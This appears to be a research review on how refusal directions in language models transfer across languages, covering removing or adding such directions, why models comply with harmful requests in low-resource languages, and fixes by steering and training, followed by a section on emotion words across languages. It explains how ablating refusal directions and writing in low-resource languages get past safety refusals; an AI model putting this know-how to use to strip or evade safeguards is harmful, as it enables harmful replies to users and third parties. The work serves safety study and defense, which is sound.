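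The table only partly supports Ivanova's conclusion that Bashkir and Tajik directions fail to reliably change refusals in any of the target languages. Removing the Tajik direction raised compliance in Belarusian from 24.7 to 71.9 per cent, an effect of 0.63 (0.472 / 0.753). That is larger than the Belarusian direction's effect of 0.56 on Tajik, which Ivanova counts as successful transfer. Removing the Tajik direction also raised compliance in English from 4.9 to 33.2 per cent, an effect of 0.30 (0.283 / 0.951), and the Bashkir direction had some effect on Belarusian. In all three cases, the 95 per cent interval lies well above the starting rate. The conclusion holds for the Bashkir and Tajik targets, and for the Bashkir direction on English.

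These effects may still not come from refusal itself. When Wang and colleagues removed one of the rejected vectors from Llama, refusals in English fell from 99 to 55 per cent, a normalised effect of 0.44. An effect of 0.30 from Tajik to English could likewise reflect general disruption to the model. Disruption is a less likely explanation for the 0.63 on Belarusian, though this compares two different models. Removing random vectors from Ivanova's model would help settle the question.

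Removing the Bashkir direction lowered compliance in Bashkir from 87.9 to 72.2 per cent, an effect of −1.30. The drop is too large to be explained by the choice of test requests. The removal may have garbled the model's Bashkir, and WildGuard may have mistaken some of the output for refusals. The effect is so negative partly because of the formula. The effect can't exceed 1, but its lower limit depends on the starting compliance rate, and is about −7.3 in Bashkir and −0.05 in English.

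When Ivanova added the English direction instead, compliance fell from 24 to 1 per cent in Belarusian, from 88 to 41 per cent in Bashkir and from 92 to 43 per cent in Tajik. The English direction stopped only about half of the harmful answers in Bashkir and Tajik, as it did in Yoruba, where Gemma's compliance fell from 58 to 28 per cent.

### Is it a refusal direction if the model does not refuse?

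In English, the model refuses nearly all of the harmful requests, so the difference in means reflects both their content and the refusal. In Tajik, it answers 92 per cent of them, so a direction computed from all the Tajik requests might reflect refusal only weakly.

A simple model makes the problem clearer. Suppose that reading a harmful request instead of a harmless one shifts the residual stream by a vector h, and that preparing to refuse shifts it by a further vector f. If the model refuses a share r of the harmful requests and a share s of the harmless ones, the difference in means is

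v = h + (r − s)·f

In English, r − s is close to 1, so v contains nearly all of f. In Tajik, r − s is 0.08 if we use Ivanova's refusal rate and assume that the model refuses no harmless requests. In Yoruba, it is 0.435 − 0.398, or about 0.04, using the rates that Aziz and colleagues measured for Qwen2.5-7B. With differences this small, v would be almost entirely h, a response to harmful content.

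Filtering the requests can prevent this. Arditi and colleagues used the first word of the reply to estimate whether the model would refuse. They dropped harmful requests that it seemed likely to answer and harmless ones that it seemed likely to refuse. Wang and colleagues applied the same kind of filter to the harmful requests in each language. Ivanova followed their procedure but does not say whether that included the filter. Aziz and colleagues describe no such filter and call their result a harmfulness direction, which is the more accurate name for a vector made without one.

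The filter leaves few examples in languages where the model rarely refuses. PolyRefuse has 260 harmful training requests per language, according to Aziz and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues sampled 128 of those that passed the filter. If the models refused training requests as often as test requests, Ivanova's model would refuse about 31 of the 260 in Bashkir and 21 in Tajik, and Llama-3.1-8B would refuse about 44 in Yoruba. More may pass, because the filter checks only how a reply begins, but some of those may be requests that the model failed to understand.

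The Bashkir and Tajik results may be weak because the directions were computed from few examples, if Ivanova filtered the requests, or because the directions mostly reflect harmful content, if the requests were unfiltered. Neither explanation requires the model to have a separate refusal mechanism for Bashkir, and the strong effect of the English direction in Bashkir suggests that it has none.

In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) measured separate directions for harmfulness and refusal in Sarvam-30B, a model from the Indian company Sarvam AI that writes out its reasoning before it replies. They tested it in English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. The harmfulness direction was the difference between harmful requests and closely matched harmless ones. The refusal direction was the difference between cases in which the model refused and cases in which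 it complied. Within each language, the two directions were nearly unrelated, with cosine similarities of 0.04 to 0.15.

Adding the harm direction while Sarvam-30B generated text made it refuse 65 per cent of the harmful requests it had previously answered in the Indic languages, compared with about 13 per cent for a random vector of the same length. The model refused only 4 per cent of harmless requests. The direction derived from refused and answered cases produced at most one refusal in five attempts. A direction can therefore control refusals even if it is not the one that distinguishes refusals from answers.

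Wang and colleagues, by contrast, found that the difference between refusing and answering did steer models. Using only harmful requests, they computed a vector by subtracting the model's average activations on requests it refused from its average on requests it answered. In six languages, adding this vector made models answer between 20 and 100 per cent of the requests they had been refusing. Subtracting it cut compliance from 100 per cent to 25 per cent or less. Some samples were tiny, however. In German, Gemma complied with only 8 of 572 requests (1.4 per cent). The models also differ from Sarvam-30B, which reasons before it answers. Kompella and Mahajan argue that its refusals develop during that reasoning.

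If the harm direction is what matters, an unfiltered Tajik direction should still work, as long as the model represents harm similarly in Tajik and English. In Ivanova's model, that direction worked partly on Belarusian and hardly at all on Bashkir, so the Tajik estimate may be noisy, or the model may represent harm only weakly in Tajik. Sarvam AI built its model for the Indic languages that Kompella and Mahajan tested, so their results may not extend to languages that a model has barely learned.

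### How parallel the directions are

Wang and colleagues attribute the transfer to the similarity of refusal directions across languages. They compared each language's refusal direction with the other languages' differences in means at every layer, and found consistently high cosine similarities at the depth from which the direction came. Kompella and Mahajan found similar results for harm directions in the middle of Sarvam-30B, with a similarity of about 0.90 between English and the Indic languages and 0.95 among the Indic languages. But similar directions do not guarantee refusals, because the model's representations of harmful and harmless requests can lie closer together in other languages than in English.

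Ivanova found that only the Belarusian refusal direction was closely aligned with the English one. At the layer used for English, the Bashkir direction had a similarity of about −0.01 to the English direction, and the Tajik and Yoruba directions also diverged from it. The similarity to English was higher at later layers for Bashkir and at earlier ones for Tajik, which a comparison at a single layer can miss.

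Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, report even less alignment. They translated an English safety dataset into Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers corrected the translations, then rewrote the requests to suit local usage and culture. The table below gives the cosine similarity between the English direction and the direction from the corrected translations.

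| Language | Mistral | Llama | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 0.07 | −0.15 | −0.04 |
| Hausa | −0.02 | −0.03 | 0.03 |
| Swahili | −0.15 | 0.46 | −0.02 |
| Twi | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.14 |

Only the Swahili direction in Llama shows much agreement with the English one. The culturally rewritten requests gave almost the same results, and within each language their directions had a similarity of at least 0.95 with those from the plain translations. Some of that similarity arises because both calculations subtract the same average for safe requests. Even so, cultural wording does not seem to be the main reason the directions differ from the English one.

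Oppong and colleagues regard these results as strong evidence against a universal representation of harm in the languages they studied. But they compared directions without adding or removing any, and they acknowledge that the evidence is correlational. Ivanova found that removing the English direction eliminated 81 per cent of refusals in Bashkir, even though the Bashkir direction is unrelated to the English one at the layer used for steering. A low cosine similarity may therefore mean only that the direction computed from the other language is a poor estimate.

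Hausa would be a good test of whether refusal directions transfer across languages, but the results so far are unclear. When Faruna added the English refusal direction to Qwen2.5-7B, refusals of harmful Hausa requests rose by 51 points, but the model also refused half of the harmless ones. The direction made the model refuse more often without making it much better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

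### English and Chinese in a diffusion model

All the models so far write one token after another. A masked diffusion language model starts with a reply made up of blanks and fills them in over several rounds, and can use the text on both sides of each blank. In *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Shnaidman, Feiglin and colleagues (2025) tested whether refusal directions also transfer between languages in one such model, LLaDA-8B-Instruct, whose training data consisted mainly of English, Chinese and code. They computed the direction using only the harmful requests that the model refused, so there is less doubt here about what the contrast set contains.

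Shnaidman and colleagues removed the refusal direction while the model replied to 100 harmful requests, and used Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier, to judge the replies. Without steering, the classifier rated 99 to 100 per cent of replies safe in both English and Chinese. Removing the English direction reduced the share to 16 per cent in English and 31 per cent in Chinese. Removing the Chinese direction reduced it to 9 per cent in English, so it worked at least as well there as removing the English one. They also counted common refusal phrases, which almost disappeared in both tests. Their list of phrases is in English, so the classifier is probably the better guide for Chinese.

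They also applied the logit lens to LLaDA's middle layers. For both English and Chinese prompts, a large share of the decoded words were in Chinese script, rather than in English as in Llama-2. The two languages can evidently share a refusal direction even in a model whose middle layers do not favour English words.

The direction had no measurable effect when Shnaidman and colleagues applied it to Llama-3-8B, which generates text token by token. They take this as a sign that representations of safety depend on a model's architecture. But the same position in a vector need not have the same meaning in separately trained models, so a direction copied unchanged from one to another would probably fail even if they shared an architecture.

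## Why models still answer harmful requests in some languages

Models answer most harmful requests in Bashkir and Yoruba, even though the refusals they do produce in these languages depend largely on a direction shared with English. A shared direction is evidently not enough to make a model refuse.

A model may answer harmful requests in some languages because it hardly distinguishes harmful from harmless text in them, which would call for more training in those languages. It may also distinguish the two without this leading to a refusal, in which case a small correction might be enough.

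### The size of the gap

In 2023, *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong et al.) and *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng et al.) both found that chat models were more likely to give harmful replies in low-resource languages. Aziz and colleagues point out that counting harmful replies can't show whether a model missed the harm or recognized it but failed to act on it, because the reply is the same in both cases.

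Aziz and colleagues extended PolyRefuse, the translated set of requests, to 23 languages and sorted the languages by their share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The ten languages with more than 1 per cent each count as high-resource. The six with less than 0.1 per cent each count as low-resource: Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba. The models refused the following percentages of harmful requests.

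| Model | High-resource languages | Low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 94.5 | 70.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.6 | 28.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.5 | 32.5 |
| Average | 87.9 | 43.9 |

The seven languages in between averaged 78.9 per cent. In the low-resource languages, the models refused only 9.8 per cent of harmless requests, so they usually still treated harmful and harmless requests differently. Qwen in Amharic was an exception, refusing 4.4 per cent of harmful requests and 5.4 per cent of harmless ones.

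### How well models separate harmful from harmless requests

Wang and colleagues favour the explanation that models are worse at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones in some languages. When they plotted the models' activations, harmful and harmless requests formed distinct clusters in English but overlapped more in other languages. The harmful requests that the models answered lay between the two clusters.

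To measure the overlap, they used the silhouette score. For each request, let a be its average distance from the other requests in its own group, and b its average distance from the requests in the other group. The score is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

If a request is at distance 2 from its own group and 3 from the other group, its score is (3 − 2)/3 = 0.33. The average score over all requests is close to 1 when the groups are compact and far apart, and close to 0 when they overlap. The table shows the scores for two of the models alongside their compliance rates on harmful requests.

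| Language | Llama-3.1-8B, score | Llama-3.1-8B, compliance (%) | Gemma-2-9B, score | Gemma-2-9B, compliance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.50 | 1.9 | 0.31 | 0.4 |
| German | 0.22 | 3.5 | 0.29 | 1.4 |
| Chinese | 0.23 | 11.9 | 0.28 | 3.1 |
| Thai | 0.24 | 10.0 | 0.28 | 4.5 |
| Yoruba | 0.32 | 82.9 | 0.23 | 56.6 |

The lower a language's score in Gemma, the more harmful requests the model answers, which fits the explanation. Llama doesn't follow this pattern. It refuses nearly every harmful request in German, the language with the lowest score, but answers more than four in five in Yoruba, which has the second-highest. Yoruba also has the second-highest score in Qwen2.5-7B.

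Wang and colleagues explain that the harmful Yoruba requests form a compact cluster, which raises the score even though the two groups are poorly separated. That may be right, but then the score reflects both compactness and separation, and only separation matters to their argument.

Ivanova's results for Qwen2.5-14B fit weak recognition better.

| Language | Silhouette score | Compliance (%) |
|---|---|---|
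| English | 0.356 | 4.9 |
| Belarusian | 0.169 | 24.7 |
| Yoruba | 0.085 | 61.5 |
| Tajik | 0.065 | 92.0 |
| Bashkir | 0.046 | 87.9 |

Only Tajik and Bashkir are out of order, and their compliance rates are close. Ivanova measured every language at layer 30, the best layer for English, but the Bashkir and Tajik directions resemble the English one more at other layers, so the scores may understate the separation in these two languages. Scores from different models are hard to compare. Yoruba scores 0.29 in Qwen2.5-7B, more than three times its score in the 14B model, yet the smaller model answers harmful Yoruba requests more often.

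A low silhouette score is possible even when the groups are easy to tell apart. Suppose that requests vary in 100 dimensions, with a standard deviation of 1 in each, and that the harmful and harmless means are 4 apart along one of them. Two requests from the same group are typically √200 ≈ 14.1 apart, and two from different groups √216 ≈ 14.7. The silhouette score is then about 0.04, close to Bashkir's. But a threshold halfway between the means along that one dimension sorts 97.7 per cent of requests correctly. The silhouette score is low because it includes the variation in the other 99 dimensions, which a model can ignore if it uses the right direction.

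### Recognition without refusal

Aziz and colleagues instead computed a single harmfulness direction from the ten high-resource languages together and scored each request by its projection onto it. In most of the 23 languages, a random harmful request scored higher than a random harmless one more than 85 per cent of the time. Even the weakest low-resource results were far above the 50 per cent expected by chance. In the high-resource languages, removing this direction almost eliminated refusals in Qwen and cut them to below 15 per cent in Gemma and Llama. So the models have a direction that affects refusal and still separates harmful from harmless requests in languages where they often fail to refuse.

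In low-resource languages, however, harmful requests score lower on average, so fewer of them score high enough for the model to refuse. Suppose the scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 and the model refuses any request that scores above 2.

| | English | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of harmful requests | 3 | 1.5 |
| Average score of harmless requests | 0 | −0.5 |
| Harmful requests refused | 97.7% | 15.9% |
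| Harmless requests refused | almost none | almost none |

In B, the model answers 84 per cent of harmful requests, although the harmful and harmless groups are still 2 apart, or four standard deviations. If the threshold were 0.5 instead of 2, the model would refuse 97.7 per cent of the harmful requests and 2.3 per cent of the harmless ones.

Two of Aziz and colleagues' experiments support this account. In the first, adding increasing amounts of the direction to Qwen raised refusals of harmful requests in the low-resource languages, but refusals peaked at a larger amount than in the high-resource ones. In the second, they classified requests by their scores. A threshold set on high-resource languages often worked badly in other languages, especially in Qwen and Llama, but one or two examples of each kind of request in the target language were often enough to improve it.

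With so few examples, adjusting the threshold usually worked better than computing a new direction in the target language. A threshold is a single number, while a direction consists of thousands. This difference may help explain why Ivanova's Bashkir and Tajik directions had weak effects, even though the English direction worked in both languages.

The harmful and harmless requests in PolyRefuse also differ in topic and style, because the harmful ones come from safety tests and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. A direction could therefore separate them partly by topic. To check, Aziz and colleagues tried their classifiers on two other safety collections, MultiJail and IndoSafety. The best classifier for Gemma had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two classes) of 93 per cent on MultiJail and 90 per cent on IndoSafety. For Llama, a classifier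 given no examples from IndoSafety reached only 56 per cent, barely above chance, and one example of each kind raised this to 71 per cent. The evidence that the model recognises harmful requests is therefore much stronger for Gemma than for Llama.

Oppong and colleagues found far less recognition of harm in low-resource languages. They measured the gap between harmful and harmless requests along the English direction, as a percentage of the gap in English. The figure was 27 per cent for Swahili in Llama and below 10 per cent for every other combination of language and model in their main results. For Amharic in Qwen2.5 it was −1.2 per cent, meaning that harmful requests scored slightly lower than harmless ones.

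This is hard to reconcile with scores that rank Amharic requests far better than chance. The two teams used different requests, and Oppong and colleagues derived their direction from English alone. They also reported their main results at layer 16 for every model, whereas Aziz and colleagues used the layer where removing the direction had the largest effect: 10 in Llama, 15 in Qwen and 20 in Gemma. Running both measurements on the same requests would show which difference matters.

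Oppong and colleagues found that a classifier trained on English often gave harmful Hausa and Twi requests a low probability of being unsafe, which is compatible with either explanation. The model may not recognise the harm, or the classifier's scores could be lower for all requests in those languages, with harmful requests still scoring above harmless ones.

The two explanations also overlap. A harmful request that scores 3 in English and 1.5 in language B produces a weaker signal in language B, which could equally be called weak recognition or failed action. The title of Aziz and colleagues' paper attributes the failures to action alone, but they conclude only that a complete absence of information about harm cannot explain many of them. Requests that a model still answers after researchers have raised the score are better evidence of failed action.

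*Steering the Language Axis* (2026) reports that steering a Spanish refusal in Llama towards English changed the language of the reply, but it remained a refusal. The paper concludes that safety training in English inherently generalises to other languages, provided that the model can express the refusal in them. The test does not support such a broad claim, because it began with requests that the model already refused in Spanish. It shows that the language of a reply and whether it is a refusal can change separately, but harmful requests in Amharic or Khmer often do not trigger a refusal in the first place.

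### Correcting the threshold

If low scores cause the failures, a separate classifier with a better threshold could determine when to add the refusal signal. To build one, Aziz and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction for each high-resource language and combined these directions into a ten-dimensional space. They then trained the classifier in this space on requests in the high-resource languages, plus 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests in the target language. While the model replied, they added the harmfulness direction if the classifier labeled the request harmful and removed it otherwise.

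They measured success by selectivity, the refusal rate for harmful requests minus the rate for harmless ones. A model that refuses everything or nothing scores 0. The table compares their method with two earlier steering methods, CAST and AdaSteer, with results averaged over three models and six low-resource languages. All figures are percentages or percentage-point differences.

| Method | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | Selectivity |
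|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 43.9 | 9.8 | 34.1 |
| CAST, with the same examples | 51.9 | 18.3 | 33.6 |
| AdaSteer, with the same examples | 59.6 | 52.8 | 6.8 |
| Calibrated classifier, no target-language examples | 54.5 | 10.1 | 44.4 |
| Calibrated classifier, 32 examples of each kind | 67.2 | 12.7 | 54.5 |

CAST and AdaSteer did no better than the unsteered models, so the unsteered models are the tougher comparison. The calibrated classifier beat the unsteered models by about 20 points and barely changed accuracy on a multilingual version of MMLU.

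Without target-language examples, the method raised selectivity in Qwen and Gemma but lowered it in Llama, from 26.6 to 19.0. Adding those examples raised Llama's selectivity to 41.5. The examples don't always have to come from the target language. In Gemma, a classifier calibrated on one low-resource language worked almost as well on the others, which suggests that the scores shift in a similar way across these languages. In Llama, such a classifier lost much of its accuracy on the other languages.

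Even with the best version, the model did not refuse a third of harmful requests. Aziz and colleagues divided these failures into requests the classifier wrongly judged harmless and requests the model answered even though the method had added the direction. Combining their figures with the refusal rates gives the following breakdown of every 100 harmful requests.

| Model | Refused | Not refused: classifier missed the harm | Not refused: direction added without success |
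|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 90.8 | 8.6 | 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.7 | 12.0 | 25.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0 | 25.9 | 26.2 |

In Gemma, low scores seem to explain nearly all of the failures that the method can fix, and a better classifier could fix most of the rest. Qwen and Llama did not refuse about a quarter of harmful requests even after the classifier had caught them and the method had raised their scores. These are the clearest cases of failed action. Either something later in the model prevents the refusal, or the added direction differs from the one these models need in those languages. The classifier's mistakes are harder to interpret because the model may contain information about harm outside the ten dimensions.

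Averages also hide how much results differ between languages. With the full method, Qwen refused 87 per cent of harmful Yoruba requests but also 49 per cent of harmless ones. Llama still refused only about a third of harmful requests in Amharic and Yoruba.

The refusal rates are approximate. GPT-4o-mini judged the replies and agreed with human judges on 92.5 per cent of a sample of 600. It was more likely to wrongly label a reply as a refusal than to miss a refusal, so the true rates may be somewhat lower.

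### Pushing every request towards refusal

Faruna's refusal anchoring uses no classifier and no examples from the target language. It sets a minimum t for the projection of the residual stream x onto the English refusal direction u:

x′ = x + max(0, t − x·u)·u

The method raises any projection below t to exactly t and leaves higher ones unchanged. In the earlier example, with t = 3, it would move both the average harmful request in language B (1.5) and the average harmless one (−0.5) to 3. This erases the difference between them along the direction that is supposed to trigger refusals, so any remaining ability to tell them apart has to come from other parts of the model's activity.

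Some models retain that ability. In Igala, Mistral-7B still answered nearly all harmless requests, while Llama-3-8B answered none. The Mistral-7B result suggests that its refusals depend on more than this projection. Results for Qwen2.5-7B varied by language. The table shows the percentage of requests refused at the strongest setting tested.

| Language | Harmful, before | Harmful, after | Harmless, after | Selectivity, after |
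|---|---|---|---|---|
| Igbo | 22 | 60 | 10 | 50 |
| Igala | 2 | 51 | 6 | 45 |
| Yoruba | 1 | 36 | 24 | 12 |
| Hausa | 4 | 55 | 50 | 5 |
| Swahili | 2 | 13 | 12 | 1 |

Weaker steering can work better. In Hausa, with a minimum of 30 instead of 70, the model refused 26 per cent of harmful requests and 12 per cent of harmless ones, a selectivity of 14 percentage points. The sample was small, with about 100 harmful and 50 harmless requests per language. Refusal rates without steering also differ between studies. Faruna found that Qwen2.5-7B refused 1 per cent of harmful Yoruba requests, while Aziz and colleagues found 43.5 per cent for the same model, using different requests and a different way of counting refusals.

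The largest gains were in Llama-3.1-70B, where refusals of harmful requests rose by 96 to 100 percentage points in Yoruba, Igala, Igbo and Hausa. A manual check found that most of the apparent refusals in Yoruba and Igala were genuine. But Faruna did not measure how often this model refused harmless requests, which is essential to know given the result for Llama-3-8B.

Faruna also replaced the English direction in Llama-3-8B with a single feature from a sparse autoencoder. Refusals of harmful requests rose by 53 points in Hausa and by up to 70 in Igbo, but only by 6 in Yoruba. Faruna says this version avoids the excessive refusals, but infers this from a smaller change in the model's word probabilities, without counting refusals of harmless requests.

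A feature that signals refusal in English may also have a different meaning in another language. In Gemma-2-2B, stronger activation of one autoencoder feature went with more refusals of English prompts but fewer refusals of Japanese ones. The feature's coefficients in a simple statistical model of refusal were 0.98 for English and −0.79 for Japanese.

This is weak evidence of a change in meaning. The feature stood out among about 16,000 because it correlated with refusal in English, so chance alone would make it look less reliable in a second language. An automated judge also labeled each reply using only its first 30 tokens. If Japanese refusals tend to begin with a polite preamble, the judge may have counted some of them as answers. A stronger test would increase the feature's activity in both languages and measure whether refusals rise or fall.

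### Training models to refuse in several languages

The usual alternative to steering is to train the model on examples of refusals. In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) tested how many languages those examples need to cover. They built RefusEU, a collection of harmful prompts in 12 European languages, with each prompt paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. They took versions of Llama-3.1 from which other developers had removed the refusal direction and trained them to prefer the refusals to the harmful answers.

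The table shows how often the models gave harmful replies in the six languages that Krasnodębska and colleagues class as low-resource: Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian.

| Model or training data | Training examples | 8B model (%) | 70B model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | – | 18.5 | 4.4 |
| Refusal direction removed | – | 59.0 | 68.7 |
| English only | 2,889 | 3.3 | 9.1 |
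| Six high-resource languages | 17,334 | 3.9 | 5.2 |
| All languages except English | 31,779 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| All twelve languages | 34,668 | 6.0 | 0.8 |

Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that training only in English is not enough to make a model safe in other languages. After English-only training, the larger model still gave harmful replies to 20 per cent of the Slovenian prompts and 14 per cent of the Slovak ones. In the smaller model, however, English-only training worked better than training in all twelve languages, even though it used a twelfth of the examples. It also reduced the share of the smaller model's replies that were in the language of the prompt, by nearly 40 per cent in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. Because the amounts of training data differed, it is hard to tell how much of the larger model's improvement came from the extra languages and how much from the extra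 examples.

The transfer was also lopsided, much as it was for Ivanova's directions. Training the 8B model only in English reduced harmful replies in Latvian from 54 to 6 per cent. Training it only in Latvian reduced them to 8 per cent in Latvian but left them at 35 per cent in English. Examples in a language the model knows well seem to change something it also uses for other languages, while the effect of examples in a weaker language seems more limited to that language.

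These rates look much better than those from steering, but the tests differ too much for a direct comparison. Polish counts as a high-resource language on Aziz and colleagues' scale, and the models have probably seen far more Czech than Khmer. The same automated procedure produced both the training and test prompts in RefusEU, though the models also improved on two other collections of toxic prompts.

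The bigger gap in the evidence is again whether models also refuse harmless requests. Every preferred reply in RefusEU is a refusal, and Krasnodębska and colleagues' main results do not include a refusal rate for harmless requests. Scores on multilingual MMLU barely fell, but a multiple-choice exam is a poor test of whether a model will refuse to help with an ordinary letter.

Other methods try to reduce the need for safety examples in every language. *Align Once, Benefit Multilingually* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds a term to ordinary safety training to reward the model for representing the same content along similar directions in different languages. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* calculates a change to a small set of neurons it identifies as important for safety, without further training.

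A model can also reliably refuse harmful prompts in one language by replying in another. When Krasnodębska and colleagues tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on RefusEU, it gave harmful replies to at most 2 per cent of prompts in each of the 12 languages. It almost always replied with the same short refusal in English.

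## What human languages share in their words for emotion

Languages divide feelings up in different ways. Some use a single word for pity and love, for example, so a direction computed from English emotion words may have no exact match in them. Differences in refusal between languages mostly come from training, because developers train chat models to refuse requests, but words for feelings are much older than the models.

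Psychologists and linguists have compared emotion words across languages since the mid-twentieth century. Most of their evidence suggests that languages share a distinction between pleasant and unpleasant but differ more on particular emotions. However, one large comparison of English and Japanese speakers found the reverse.

### Three dimensions of connotation

In the 1950s, the psychologist Charles Osgood introduced the semantic differential, a method in which people rate a word like "thunder" on scales between opposite adjectives, such as "kind" and "cruel". Thunder is not literally kind or cruel, so people have to answer metaphorically, and their answers reflect the feeling attached to the word more than its dictionary definition.

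Many of the scales measure nearly the same thing. For example, people who rate something as kind also tend to rate it as pleasant. The statistical technique of factor analysis can replace such overlapping scales with a few underlying dimensions, and Osgood most often found three dimensions. The pairs of adjectives below come from *Observer Bias*, a study of how temperament affects people's perception of word meanings.

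| Dimension | Examples of scales |
|---|---|
| Evaluation | pleasant–irritating, kind–cruel |
| Potency | strong–weak, massive–miniature |
| Activity | energetic–constrained, fast–slow |

Anger and sadness are both unpleasant, so evaluation alone can't distinguish them. They differ on the other two dimensions, because anger is typically strong and active, while sadness is typically weak and passive.

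*Cross-cultural universals of affective meaning* (Osgood, May and Miron, 1975) presented evidence that these three dimensions recur across cultures. According to *Cultural variations in sentiments* (Heise, 2014), the project eventually covered 30 cultures and more than 21 languages, and the dimensions appeared in all 30 cultures.

Two cultures can share a dimension and still disagree about where words belong on it. Both might sort words from good to bad, but one might put "police" near the good end and the other near the bad end. Heise reanalysed the ratings from 17 of the cultures and found that feelings about most concepts were remarkably similar. But Heise compared the differences between cultures with the differences between concepts. This is a generous standard, because people everywhere feel so differently about mothers and diseases that disagreements between cultures look small by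 comparison.

Researchers also disagree about which three dimensions are the right ones. *Ousiometrics* (2026) argues that power, danger and structure describe the meanings of words better than valence, arousal and dominance, the usual modern counterparts of Osgood's three. Choosing different axes does not change how the words are arranged relative to one another, so two cultures could arrange their words alike even if "good to bad" were not the best axis for describing the arrangement.

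### One word for two emotions

A semantic differential requires people to fill in questionnaires in every language. In *Emotion semantics show both cultural variation and universal structure*, Jackson, Watts and colleagues (2019) instead used a database of vocabulary from 2,474 languages to look for colexification, where a language uses one word for two concepts.

The Persian word "ænduh" means both grief and regret. In the Sirkhi dialect of Dargwa, a language of the North Caucasus, "dard" means both grief and anxiety. English has separate words for all three emotions. Jackson and colleagues infer that Persian speakers may understand grief as closer to regret, and Dargwa speakers may understand it as closer to anxiety.

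When a language uses one word for two concepts, that is weak evidence that its speakers see the concepts as similar. English speakers use "draw" for pulling a cart and for making a picture, but they don't think of the two activities as similar. The evidence is stronger when many languages use one word for the same two concepts. Earlier research on 81 languages found that they were more likely to use one word for "water" and "sea" than for "sun" and "water".

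Jackson and colleagues built networks from words that name more than one emotion. Each of 24 emotion concepts was a point, and a line joined two points if a language used one word for both. The more languages did so, the heavier the line. They made one network for all the languages and one for each of 20 language families. Persian, for example, uses one word for grief and regret, which adds to the line between them in its family's network. Dargwa uses one word for grief and anxiety, which adds to that line in the network for a different family. An algorithm then divided each network into clusters of concepts with especially strong links to one another.

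To compare two families, they calculated the adjusted Rand index, which measures how far two sets of clusters agree. Suppose there were only four concepts. One family puts anxiety with fear, and grief with regret. The other puts anxiety, grief and regret together and leaves fear by itself. The first family joins two pairs of concepts, the second joins three, and they have one pair in common, grief and regret. Four concepts make six possible pairs, so chance alone would give 2 × 3 / 6 = 1 pair in common. The index is

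(pairs in common − pairs expected by chance) / (average number of pairs joined − pairs expected by chance)

which here is (1 − 1) / (2.5 − 1) = 0. Identical clusters would score 1, and a negative score would mean less agreement than chance. The example is a simplified version of a real contrast. Anxiety was closely related to fear in the Tai-Kadai family, which includes Thai, but more closely related to grief and regret in the Austroasiatic family, which includes Vietnamese.

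The average scores for real emotion concepts were also low. Colour concepts from the same database provide a comparison.

| Families compared | Emotion concepts | Colour concepts |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of families | 0.09 | 0.35 |
| Only pairs more similar than chance | 0.22 | 0.41 |

Some networks have few lines, which leaves concepts isolated and can make the index artificially low. But even among the pairs of families that clearly resembled each other (second row), agreement about emotions was modest. The colour scores make it less likely that the low emotion scores result from how the database labels concepts.

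Geographically closer language families tended to have more similar emotion clusters, but the relationship was weak. The correlation between distance and similarity was −0.26, so distance accounts for about 7 per cent of the variation. Neighbours borrow from each other and often share ancestors, and this analysis does not separate the two. Heise, by contrast, found that geography did not explain which cultures felt similarly about concepts in general.

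### What organises the clusters

Jackson and colleagues next tested whether some property of the emotions could predict their clusters. They asked 200 people online to rate the emotion concepts and five neutral words, such as "ordinary" and "indifferent", on six dimensions. They used these ratings in a statistical model to predict which cluster a concept belonged to, then removed one dimension at a time and recorded how much worse the model fitted the data.

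| Dimension removed | Average loss of fit |
|---|---|
| Valence | 323.5 |
| Activation (arousal) | 208.8 |
| Approach or avoidance | 35.8 |
| Certainty | 30.3 |
| Dominance | 26.2 |
| Sociality | 7.4 |

Valence was the best predictor in 13 of the 19 language families for which the model worked, and arousal was in the other six. This is compatible with the large differences between families, because anxiety can be close to fear in one family and to grief in another, and both are unpleasant emotions.

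The neutral words may have biased the test somewhat toward valence and arousal over dimensions such as sociality. The model measured how well each dimension separated the clusters from words like "ordinary", which by definition are neither pleasant nor exciting.

The ratings also came from one group of people, not from speakers of each language. They can show that this group's sense of what is pleasant predicts how distant languages group their emotion words, but not how pleasant speakers of those languages find a particular emotion.

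Clusters rarely mixed pleasant and unpleasant emotions, but some Austronesian languages have one word for both "pity" and "love". Their speakers may think of pity as more positive than English speakers do, or of love as more negative. If English speakers rated pity at 3 out of 10 for pleasantness and love at 9, a researcher would give the Austronesian word a 3 by translating it as "pity" and a 9 by translating it as "love". Averaging the two would give 6, but only people who use the word can judge whether that is right.

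### English as a yardstick

The linguist Anna Wierzbicka has long objected to using English emotion words as the standard for all languages. *"Sadness" and "anger" in Russian* (Wierzbicka, 1998) argues that Russian has no exact equivalents of "sad" and "angry", and that English has none of "grust'" and "pečal'", two Russian words close to sadness, or of "serdit'sja", roughly to be angry. A Russian psychologist would be as justified in calling "grust'" a universal human emotion as an English-speaking one is in calling sadness one.

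The psychologist James Russell reached a similar view in a major 1991 review, warning that a cautious researcher would no longer assume that emotion words translate one-to-one. He relied partly on ethnographers, who had reported that some accepted translations were wrong. One of them, Robert Levy, described how Tahitians use general terms, such as feeling ill, troubled or fatigued, where Westerners would speak of sadness.

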